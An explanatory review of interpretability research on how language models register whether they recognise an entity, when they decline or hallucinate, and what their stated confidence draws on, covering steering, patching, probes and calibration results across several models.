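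At each layer of a network, the activity at a given word is a long list of numbers. Many researchers think that each feature mixed into this list has its own direction, a fixed pattern across the whole list. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns to separate the mixture. It converts the activity x into a longer list of strengths, a₁, a₂ and so on, and sets any strength below a learned threshold to zero. It then rebuilds the activity from its own stock of directions:

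x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction and b is a constant. Training penalizes errors in the rebuilt activity and the number of strengths that aren't zero, so the autoencoder learns to describe each word with only a few directions. Researchers work out what a direction stands for by looking at the text that activates it. They can also use steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activity while the model runs, and see how the output changes.

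In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method on Google's Gemma 2 models. They had each model complete facts about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the other entities. For each direction, they subtracted the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known ones, then kept the directions that separated the two groups well for all four types of entity. One of these directions was active for "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine," and another for "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine."

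Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are imperfect, since a model might guess some facts or fail to recall the particular ones they asked about. As a check, they tested the directions on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" directions were active more often on these titles, and the "known" directions less often.

Steering changed whether the chat version of the model answered. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every time. Adding the "known" direction made it decline slightly less often than usual, and in one example led it to invent facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the weights so that the network could no longer write to the "unknown" direction. The effects were weaker in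 a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders had learned these directions from the model before post-training, which suggests that post-training taught the model to decline by using a signal it already had.

The directions also affected recall. The attention heads that carry facts about a name to the end of the question attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering toward "unknown" reduced that attention even for known names. When asked the yes-or-no question "Are you sure you know" the player or movie, the model leaned toward "yes" even for unknown entities. Adding the "known" direction strengthened that tendency, so the signal can influence a model's answers about its own knowledge, though the effect in this test was small.

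### Declining by default

In March 2025, Anthropic described how a similar signal works in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays and compared the result with that for Michael Batkin, a name the model didn't recognize.

The researchers found that the model declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active for almost any user question and pushes the model to say that it doesn't have enough information. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow the model to answer that he plays basketball. The name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model said, quite consistently, that he plays chess.

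The circuit can also fail without any interference. If the model recognizes a name but has stored little else about the person, the "known entity" features may still suppress the default refusal, and the model makes up a plausible answer. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy didn't write. Several of the "known entity" features were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

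### Does the signal control answers under normal conditions?

Even if steering along a direction changes a model's behavior, the model may not normally rely on that direction. Ferrando's team added the directions at about twice the overall strength of the activity it altered. The interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku also had to be very strong compared with the features' natural activity, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

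Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this in the smaller Gemma model. They reproduced the separation of known from unknown entities and the strong effect of steering. They then paired questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones, and copied a feature's natural value from one to the other. Suppose a model refuses 60% of questions about unknown entities and 10% of those about known ones. If copying the "unknown" value into the known questions raises refusals to 15%, the feature has reproduced a tenth of the natural 50-point difference.

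In the real experiment, copying the published features' values reproduced only a small fraction of the difference. Refusals rose substantially only when Che and Li pushed the "unknown" feature beyond its natural range. A separate direction for refusing instructions did have an effect at natural values, so their method was strong enough to detect one. The model also answered questions less accurately when they named an entity by a rare alias instead of its common name, and raising the "known" feature to its common-name level didn't restore the lost accuracy.

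This is good evidence that the two published features do not by themselves determine whether Gemma answers or declines. Gemma may still use the same information in another form. When Che and Li instead used the average difference in activity between known and unknown entities as the direction, copying its natural values had a strong effect in Llama. But swapping in the values for known entities did little to stop Llama from declining, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. In Gemma, the pattern was reversed.

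The link is clearer in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) steered the model along a familiarity direction, which raised refusals to 100% for famous athletes and lowered them to zero for obscure and invented ones. Steering has the weakness already described, but the paper also examined the model's behavior without it. The model sometimes declined to answer about famous athletes, mostly those with lower familiarity scores (AUROC 0.955 for predicting refusals). Among the obscure and invented names, the score didn't predict which ones the model would decline. A separate direction in later layers also controlled refusal without changing familiarity, so familiarity seems to be one input to the decision to decline.

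Whether a model acts on the signal probably depends a lot on its post-training. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested several models on people of varying fame. Some models usually declined to describe little-known people, while others always produced a confident biography.

### Recognizing a name is not having the fact

A familiarity signal depends on the name in a question, not on the particular fact requested. A model that has stored nothing about the Boardwalk club, where Oasis played its first gig, will still recognize the band's name, and its "known entity" features will be just as active when a user asks about that gig as when they ask about the band's biggest hit.

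The best evidence for this gap comes from *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026). Brzezinka asked four Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion weights, about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Before a model began its answer, a simple classifier using its internal activity could separate famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Measures of how concentrated the activity was, which needed no training, scored 0.95 to 1.00. They did about as well at separating famous names from obscure real ones, so the models weren't just reacting to odd spellings.

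The smallest model already had this signal at close to full strength, but its answers were poor. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete, and counted the athlete as fully correct only if a strict grader passed all five:

| Model size | Famous athletes fully correct, out of 42 | Correct under lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
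| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

The strict counts are somewhat too harsh, because the grader could fail an answer just for being cut off at the length limit. In many of the real errors, the model identified the person correctly but added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The models had stored who these people were, but not everything they claimed about them. Across 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, they declined to answer only twice and hedged only once.

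Models can be wrong about which names they recognize. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognize 14 to 20% of made-up names. Both models also recognized nearly all the real public figures, so users who asked only about famous people would not notice these false claims.

Signals about particular answers also exist, but they are weaker. The scores below measure how well they predict whether an answer is correct, not whether the model has stored the fact. Ferrando and colleagues found a direction in another Gemma model that was active in text about undisclosed or uncertain information. Its activity before the model answered separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. For the famous athletes in Brzezinka's study, internal measures gave inconsistent results. A classifier on the largest model had the best score, 0.93, but this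 came from a small set of names and many comparisons. A measure based on sampling agreement reached 0.87 on the same task, although it was worse than the internal measures at telling famous names from invented ones.

### Popular answers

The answer, like the name in the question, can be familiar to the model. A model that doesn't know who directed a movie may guess a well-known director, and may give that name a high probability partly because it is well known.

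Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, looked for this pattern in six models. They asked the models who directed 10,964 movies, who performed 2,157 songs and where 13,309 basketball players were born. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of languages in which it has a Wikipedia page, and the link between the entity in the question and the answer by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. They measured confidence by the average probability of the answer's tokens, so the results don't directly concern stated confidence.

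Depending on the subject, about 40 to 70% of the wrong answers examined were more popular than the correct ones. The pattern was strongest for basketball. When GPT-3.5 named the wrong birthplace, the median wrong city had pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the correct one, and only 13% of the wrong answers were distinct, so the model was naming the same cities repeatedly. Movies fit the pattern less well, since the median wrong director had pages in 5 languages and the correct one in 21. GPT-3.5's typical error about a movie was therefore an obscure name, which is hard to explain by a bias toward famous names.

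To see what confidence depended on, Ni and colleagues computed partial correlations. A partial correlation measures how closely two things vary together after removing what other measured factors can explain. These are the ranges across models for wrong answers only, with three of the six models tested on basketball:

| Correlation of confidence with | Movies | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
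| How often question and answer appear together | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.10 to 0.04 |
| Popularity of the answer | −0.11 to 0.31 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.10 to 0.10 |

For movies and songs, the models tended to be more confident in a wrong answer if it often appeared alongside the subject of the question. The popularity of the answer alone had a weaker and less consistent effect. The pattern also held in larger models. For wrong movie answers, the correlation between confidence and joint appearances was 0.20, 0.22 and 0.23 in Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

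Despite these correlations, the confidence can still be partly grounded in stored information. A model that names a movie's producer when asked for its director has probably stored a real link between the movie and that person, and its confidence may well depend on that link, even though it is the wrong one for the question. Joint appearances are also informative, since correct answers usually have more of them. When Ni and colleagues used the popularity measures to adjust confidence, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and the ECE from 0.356 to 0.050.

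#### How much of the effect comes from the questions?

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (August 2026) gave 22 open models four-option multiple-choice questions. They measured each option's popularity by Wikipedia page views, scaled so that the most popular option in each question scored 1, and used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. Confidence stayed between about 0.54 and 0.59 whether the chosen option was unpopular, moderately popular or very popular, but accuracy was 0.45 for unpopular choices and 0.03 for very popular ones.

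Most of that drop comes from the way the researchers built the questions. Their detailed breakdown uses a version in which all three wrong options are more popular than the correct one. For example, the wrong options might score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 for popularity, and the correct one 0.2. A model that picks at random has no preference for popular options, but it will be right only when it picks the least popular one. Its accuracy therefore falls sharply as the popularity of its chosen option rises, while its confidence stays at 0.25.

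A fairer comparison uses different versions of the same questions. Across the 22 models, average accuracy was 42.5% with randomly chosen wrong options, 43.8% when all the wrong options were more popular than the correct one, and 43.3% when they were all less popular. Using more popular wrong options therefore did not lower average accuracy, although Abdallah and colleagues note that some of these options may have been easy to rule out because they had little to do with the question.

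They also argue that lack of knowledge can't explain many of the errors models made when the wrong options were popular, because the models got 29% of those questions right when the wrong options were unpopular. But average accuracy was nearly the same in both versions, so about as many answers must have changed in the opposite direction. More capable models provide better evidence of a real effect, because their accuracy did fall when the researchers replaced random wrong options with popular ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%.

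The flat confidence is still a problem regardless of how the questions were built. The models assigned about the same probability to the very popular choices, nearly all of which were wrong, as to choices that were right about half the time. In this setting, a user could hardly use an option's probability to spot an error.

### Delegating a question to a teammate

A model might have a useful signal of what it knows but be bad at putting it into words. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts a method from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can skip a test they expect to fail. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how often a teammate was right on earlier questions, then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many right answers as possible. If the teammate was right 70% of the time,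 the model should answer only when its own chance of being right is above 70%.

Ackerman first tested the models on the same questions, which covered obscure facts and graduate-level science in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. If a model can tell which answers it has stored, it should keep the questions it got right in that test and delegate the ones it got wrong. It could also do this by recognizing questions that look hard for everyone, so the analysis controlled for each question's topic, length, answer type, share of numbers and symbols, and human difficulty rating where one existed. For models whose token probabilities were available, it also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

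With these controls in place, many models were still more likely to delegate questions they had earlier got wrong than ones they had got right, but the effect was small. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer was 0.3. Earlier correctness therefore accounted for at most about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation that the controls left unexplained. Few models showed the effect on all four sets.

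Correctness may be too strict a standard, since a model can be confident and wrong, so Ackerman also measured how widely each model had spread its probability over the four options in the earlier test. This spread predicted delegation better than correctness did, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. The result suggests that models have some internal signal of uncertainty and can act on it without reporting it, although the signal doesn't always match whether their answers are right.

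Cues in the questions often mattered as much or more, and nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For instance, several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at them. Habits from post-training probably interfered too. Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models were almost always too inclined to answer questions themselves. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat both the model and the teammate working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

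Newer models generally did better, and the most recent one in the study dates from August 2025, so current models may well delegate more skillfully. It is less clear whether they use a signal specific to stored facts. Ackerman expected people to judge what they know better than whether they can reason something out, but found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions in the models. A general signal of how settled an answer is would produce this result, and it would be just as strong for a false association as for a true one.

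## What does a model draw on when it states a confidence?

A model can hold a good signal about what it has stored without using that signal when it states a confidence. To find out what the stated confidence does depend on, Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced how a model produces it. They asked whether the model computes its confidence while answering or only on request, and whether that confidence reflects more than token probability.

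Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model evaluates the question and answer from scratch when asked for a rating. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, it has already evaluated the answer by the time it finishes reading or writing it, and only retrieves the result when asked. "Cached" means held in the network's activity while it processes one piece of text, with no change to the weights.

The main experiments used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. After the model answered each question, the researchers built a new prompt containing the question, the answer, a line break, instructions for choosing one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain," and finally the word "Confidence" and a colon. The model's next word was its rating.

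A language model processes text in order, so the activity at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The newline after the answer comes before the rating instructions, so any evaluation the network has made by that point can't be a response to them.

### Interfering with the newline

The researchers started by steering the model. They averaged its activity for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 rated "No chance." All 50 answers were correct, so the resulting direction doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They then added or subtracted this direction at one position and one layer at a time. Steering at the newline raised and lowered the ratings, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. It should have had no effect if the model worked out its confidence on request. Steering at the final colon was most effective in later layers,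 30 to 35. As a control, the researchers also steered at the token just after the newline, which had no effect.

Strong steering can push a network into states it would never reach by itself, which is a problem with some of the experiments on known and unknown names. Here the weaker steering kept activity within its normal variation between questions. The stronger steering pushed activity slightly outside that range on one of two measures, but it also did so at the control token, where the ratings didn't change.

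Patching tests whether the activity at one position is enough to restore a rating. The researchers took 200 answers with high ratings and replaced the activity at the answer tokens with averages from other questions, which lowered the ratings to the lowest phrase. They then restored the original activity at a single position and layer. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the control token. The just-in-time hypothesis predicts no recovery at the newline, because the model would still be evaluating a scrambled answer.

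The opposite test, noising, leaves the answer intact and replaces the activity at one position with an average over 100 other answers, half with high ratings and half with low ones. This should disrupt the rating if the rating depends on information cached at that position. Noising the newline disrupted some of the ratings, again most strongly at layer 25, while noising the control token had no effect.

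All three results could also occur if the newline held only a summary of the answer's content, which the model evaluated only when asked for a rating. To check, the researchers swapped newline activity between questions, leaving the text of each question and answer unchanged. If the newline held only content, the swap should disrupt a rating about equally whether the other answer was rated high or low, whereas if it held confidence, the rating should move toward the other answer's rating. The ratings did move that way, most strongly around layer 26, and by more than in swaps between answers with similar ratings. This is the best evidence that the newline carries an evaluation and not just the answer's content.

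### Tracing the path to the rating

Attention blocking prevents a model from using the activity at one token when it processes another. If the model evaluated its answer at the final colon, blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer should change many ratings. If it retrieved a cached result there, blocking attention from the colon to the newline should have a larger effect. The researchers tested this with the ten-phrase prompt and with a much shorter one that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

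| Prompt | What the researchers blocked | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | The colon reading the control token | about 10% |
| Digit | The colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| Digit | The colon reading the newline | about 21% |
| Digit | The newline reading the answer | about 20% |
| Phrases | All later tokens reading the newline | 20% |
| Phrases | All later tokens reading the last answer token | 50% |
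| Phrases | The same, but leaving the newline able to read it | 20% |
| Phrases | All later tokens reading any of the answer | 70% |
| Phrases | The same, but leaving the newline able to read it | 40% |

With the digit prompt, blocking the flow of information from the answer to the newline had the largest effect in layers 22 to 28, and blocking it from the newline to the colon did so in layers 30 to 36. Together with the steering results, this suggests that information about confidence passes from the answer to the newline in the middle layers, and then to the colon in somewhat later layers.

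The direct path from the newline to the colon appeared only with the digit prompt. With the ten-phrase prompt, blocking this path changed no more ratings than the control did. That prompt has more than a hundred tokens of instructions between the newline and the colon, and the information can probably travel through them instead.

Those indirect routes also weaken the case against just-in-time computation. The model evidently doesn't evaluate the answer from scratch at the colon, but the instruction tokens, which come after the request has begun, could read the answer too. The broader blocks in the table address this. Half of the ratings changed when no later token could read the last answer token, but only 20% changed when the newline alone could still read it. Much of the information therefore passes through the newline, though probably not all of it. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached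 retrieval as the dominant mechanism in the settings they studied, but not necessarily the only one.

Some evidence also suggests that written reasoning has little effect on the confidence a model states. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. They compared the confidence it stated after long reasoning with the confidence it stated when made to answer immediately. Across questions, the two had a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test set, and 0.87 and 0.78 on two others. This could happen because the model settles on its confidence early, or because its confidence depends mostly on the type of question.

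### Is stated confidence just token probability?

The probabilities of an answer's tokens predict stated confidence poorly, which suggests that it isn't only a readout of token probability. Kumaran's group summarized these probabilities by their average, lowest value, highest value, and variance, and by the values for the first and last tokens. A linear model using all six measures explained about 10% of the variance in stated confidence across answers. Adding the activity at the newline explained a further 38%. For comparison, the model's rating of the same answer in the earlier phase predicted 40% of the variance, so the ratings themselves aren't very stable.

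The 38% figure comes from layer 40, well after the layers where interfering with the newline had its greatest effect. It shows that the information is present there, but not that the model uses it. The same method could also read confidence from tokens where steering had no effect.

Interventions at a different position, the last token before the answer, are more direct evidence against a simple readout. Activity there determines the probabilities for the answer's first token, but steering, patching and noising it did not change the ratings. The model seems to evaluate the answer separately once the answer is present.

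A separate evaluation isn't necessarily more accurate. In these experiments, average token probability predicted whether an answer was right slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71). The extra information in stated confidence may not concern truth at all. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later withhold its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

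#### How far do these results extend?

The main tests told the model to give its rating without any reasoning, and every intervention at the newline had only a partial effect. Patching recovered about a quarter of the lost confidence, so most of what determines a rating lies outside that one position and layer. The researchers found broadly the same pattern with a scale from 0 to 100, with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, the one reasoning model they tested, patching and swapping worked but noising the newline didn't, apparently because confidence information was spread across the model's written reasoning. These results cover only three models, none with more than 27 billion parameters.

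The experiments also don't show what the evaluation at the newline is based on, because the researchers changed the activity produced by an answer but not what the model had stored. An evaluation of how well "Oasis" fits a question about the Boardwalk might depend on a stored link between Oasis and the Boardwalk, or on how often "Oasis" is the answer to questions about British bands. Either could produce a cached rating that moves from one question to another in a swap.

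### How much does the stated number leave out?

Even if a model has cached an evaluation of its answer, its stated confidence may convey only part of that evaluation. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions, rated its confidence in each answer, then judged whether the answer was correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, stated confidence and token probability together predicted with an AUROC of 0.715 which ones it would reject. A probe (a simple classifier trained on internal activity) reached 0.958 from the newline, before the model was asked for a verdict. This shows that the network had largely settled on a verdict that its stated confidence only partly reflected. It doesn't show that the network has a near-perfect record of its errors,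 because the probe was predicting the model's own verdicts.

The result most relevant to stored information is much weaker. When the model changed a wrong answer, newline activity predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, while stated confidence and the other outside measures did no better than chance. A model that corrects itself without help has often stored the right fact but failed to recall it the first time. Newline activity may therefore contain a faint sign of whether the model stored the fact, which doesn't show up in its stated confidence.

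The researchers use a comparison with human memory to explain how one network could produce an answer and also represent it as wrong. Someone may be unable to recall a name but still recognize that a suggested name is wrong. Similarly, the model must retrieve an answer from the question, while its activity at the newline after the answer can draw on both the question and the answer. These two processes can give different results even though they use the same weights.

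#### A number that hardly changes

In some models, the stated number conveys almost nothing. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gave 100 photographs of food to Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that accepts images, and had it choose the dish from four options. Ferdous then degraded the photographs in six ways, each at three levels of severity. Average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. The average probability of the answer's tokens was usually much better at separating right answers from wrong ones:

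| Condition | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strong motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Very low resolution | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Very low light | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The table leaves out the undamaged photographs because the model got only about one of them wrong. The gap there looks even larger (0.49 compared with 0.92). Even the first three rows rest on only about 7 to 13 errors each. Ferdous also acknowledges that the wording of the prompt may have encouraged the nearly constant number.

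In very low light, neither measure was much use. Accuracy fell by 77 percentage points, while average stated confidence fell by about 3 and average token probability by about 6. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, because the same model got 60% right at the same light level in a follow-up, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), which accepted more forms of reply. Still, a signal inside the network can clearly fail along with stated confidence.

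The follow-up also compared models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, both compressed to use less memory. The AUROC of token probability rose from 0.80 in the smaller model to 0.98 in the larger one, while that of stated confidence rose only from 0.61 to 0.69. Stated confidence should have improved more if the only problem were that small models have poor internal signals.

#### Lost information and wrong numbers

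A poorly calibrated stated confidence may still contain all the useful information. Sarfati and colleagues found that, for a smaller forecasting model with 8 billion parameters, stated confidence and a probe ranked forecasts equally well, with AUROCs of 0.758 and 0.756. The stated confidences were too high at the upper end, where forecasts made with 93% confidence came true 70% of the time. This gave them an expected calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe. Someone with this record could recalibrate the stated confidences without looking inside the network.

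However, no conversion can separate forecasts that were given the same stated confidence. In another model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe did rank forecasts better than stated confidence (AUROC 0.783 versus 0.691), so the stated numbers lacked some of the information available to the probe.

### How can a good internal signal be badly reported?

Suppose a model answers "Oasis" with a stated confidence of 95%, and removing its stored fact about the Boardwalk would weaken its internal evaluation of that answer. The stated confidence is grounded only if it would also fall. It might not fall, either because it depends on other features of the network's activity or because something else in the network pushes it up regardless.

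#### Accuracy and confidence in separate directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the first of these problems in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. They trained one probe on a model's activity when it was prompted only to answer, to predict how often it would be right over 50 attempts. They trained another on its activity when it was prompted only to say how confident it was that it could answer. Each probe learned a direction in the network's activity.

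The two directions were almost at right angles. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. To see why this matters, write **a** for the accuracy direction and **c** for the confidence direction, each with length 1. If a harder question shifts the activity by an amount d along **a**, a readout along **c** changes by

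d × (**a** · **c**) = d × cosine similarity

The cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions is 0.04, so a shift of 10 units along the accuracy direction changes the confidence readout by only 0.4. The network can therefore encode that a question is hard while its stated confidence stays almost the same.

Two probes can learn different directions even when the information they use overlaps, so Miao and Ungar also removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. A new probe for stated confidence still kept 96 to 99% of the explanatory power. This suggests that the signals for accuracy and stated confidence are mostly separate. It doesn't suggest that the network actively keeps them apart, because two unrelated directions in a network with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular.

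The relationship also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar measured how average activity differed between high and low confidence, and between high and low accuracy. When the model only had to rate its confidence, these two differences pointed partly the same way, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When the prompt asked for a rating and a solution together, they pointed in opposing directions, with a cosine as low as −0.63 in a different layer. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination." The name is somewhat misleading, because their joint prompt asks for the rating first, and they generally measured activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem seems to have been enough to produce the effect.

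They conclude that poor calibration is a failure to read out knowledge the model already has. To show that this can be fixed, they used the accuracy probe to estimate the right confidence for each question, then steered the model until it stated roughly that number. On mathematics problems, this cut the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral 7B.

Steering with the probe is a useful way to correct the model's stated confidence, but it is weaker support for the conclusion. The probe was trained on graded answers to detect which patterns of activity go with success, and its output set the target for the steering. The model had no probe to guide its ordinary reports. The probe also used activity from before the model answered, so its output may reflect how hard the problem looked rather than any stored fact.

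#### Circuits that push confidence up

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for parts of a network that raise confidence in wrong answers. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they replaced the model's answer in the prompt with the correct one and measured how strongly the model preferred a set of high numbers (from 70 to 99) over a set of low ones (from 0 to 30). They used the cases where this replacement sharply lowered the model's confidence to trace which connections had favored high numbers for the wrong answer.

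Fewer than 0.6% of the network's connections accounted for most of its preference for high numbers. With only the top 3,000 connections active, the network reproduced at least 70% of the preference, and this share leveled off above 85% as the researchers kept more connections. Removing those 3,000 instead eliminated 74 to 79% of the preference. The most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers, and at least eight of the top ten were the same across different sets of questions.

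To find out whether this circuit was responding to correctness, the researchers tried other replacement answers in the Qwen model. In one example, the question asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had wrongly answered "architect":

| Replacement answer | Example | Average change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Politician | −8.50 |
| Correct, in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
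| Wrong but plausible | Priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated | Board game | −8.68 |

Replacing the model's answer with a correct one lowered confidence about as much as replacing it with a wrong or absurd one. The circuit seems to produce high confidence for whatever the model answered, whether or not it is true. It also shared only about three of its top ten components with the circuit that retrieves the facts. A stated confidence that depended mostly on this circuit would be largely ungrounded, because it would stay high without the stored fact as long as the model gave the same answer.

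These findings don't describe every rating, because the researchers chose cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence. In other cases, the correct answer raised confidence through a different circuit, and the two circuits had none of their top ten components in common. How much a typical rating depends on each circuit is still unknown.

Weakening the overconfidence circuit greatly improved calibration. On one set of questions, overwriting the top ten components cut Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.570 to 0.018. But a low ECE doesn't mean the stated confidences still separate right answers from wrong ones. A milder adjustment left a higher ECE, 0.063, but a lower average squared error, 0.146 compared with 0.161. The stronger intervention probably removed some useful differences in confidence between answers along with the excess confidence.

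#### Certainty as the default

The same internal signal can also affect one form of report but not another. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short stories about, for example, a pencil in a red, white or blue box. The pencil must be in the blue box if the story rules out red and white, but only might be there if the story rules out white alone. All the evidence is in the prompt, so these tests concern how the model expresses uncertainty, not what it has stored.

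When the story left the answer open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in a sentence, 27% when it could say "I don't know," and 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5. The last figure is high even though only a 5 counted as certain. But the scoring prompt had the model give a number without first writing an answer, and a model might reasonably be certain that the answer is "maybe."

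The researchers then identified 20 internal features that push the model toward words such as "might" and "could." Suppressing these features cut its rate of correctly expressed uncertainty from 99% to zero. Suppressing the 20 features most associated with certainty changed nothing. The model apparently sounds certain unless a small group of features makes it sound unsure.

Tripling the strength of the uncertainty features corrected about 94% of the 34 errors in sentences, for example by changing "is" to "might", and 30 of the 82 cases in which the model should have said "I don't know." It corrected only 1 of the 241 errors in numerical scores. Before the increase, the model had assigned an average probability of 0.95 to the score "5" in those cases, and the increase was too weak to change its choice.

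## Does stated confidence predict that an answer is right, or that the model will stand by it?

Gemma 3 27B seems to evaluate an answer before anyone asks it for a rating. It could be evaluating how likely the answer is to be true, or whether to go through with it. The two are hard to tell apart because the doubtful answers a model holds back are usually the ones most likely to be wrong. Kumaran adapted a method from research on rodents to separate them. In the original experiments, an animal smells a mixture of odors and goes left or right depending on which is stronger. It then waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts a new trial, and its willingness to wait indicates how sure it is of its choice. Kumaran could measure a language model's confidence separately from its decision and check whether the confidence predicted the decision.

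### Answering first, deciding later

The model first answers a multiple-choice question. In a second prompt, it receives the question and the answer it chose, and rates its confidence with either one of the ten confidence phrases or a number from 0 to 100. In a third prompt, it receives the question and answer again, without the rating, and either gives the answer to an imaginary user or abstains, which counts as "I don't know." This choice is mentioned only in the third prompt, which also includes a warning that some questions have no correct option and an instruction to play safe.

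Kumaran also recorded the token probability of the chosen option, calibrated on a separate set of questions. For each measure of confidence, the decision-truth gap compares how well it predicts two outcomes for the same answers:

decision-truth gap = AUROC for abstaining − AUROC for correctness

The AUROC for abstaining is the chance that a randomly chosen answer the model gave has higher confidence than a randomly chosen answer it withheld. A positive gap means the measure predicts whether the model will answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

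Kumaran tested four models that answered without written reasoning, on SimpleQA and on harder science questions with ten options from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. Across these eight pairings, the confidence phrases predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65, and calibrated token probability with 0.62 to 0.80. The median gap was +0.13 for phrases, +0.20 for numbers and +0.02 for token probability. These are the results on SimpleQA:

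| Model | Phrases: correctness | Phrases: abstaining | Gap | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: abstaining | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.560 | 0.786 | +0.23 | 0.623 | 0.765 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.533 | 0.796 | +0.26 | 0.663 | 0.635 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.587 | 0.707 | +0.12 | 0.742 | 0.845 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.557 | 0.653 | +0.10 | 0.734 | 0.673 | −0.06 |

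Gemma 4's confidence phrases were barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they predicted its later decisions well. For GPT-4o, though, token probability predicted abstaining much better than the phrases did (0.845 compared with 0.707). Across models, the phrases reveal little about whether an answer is right.

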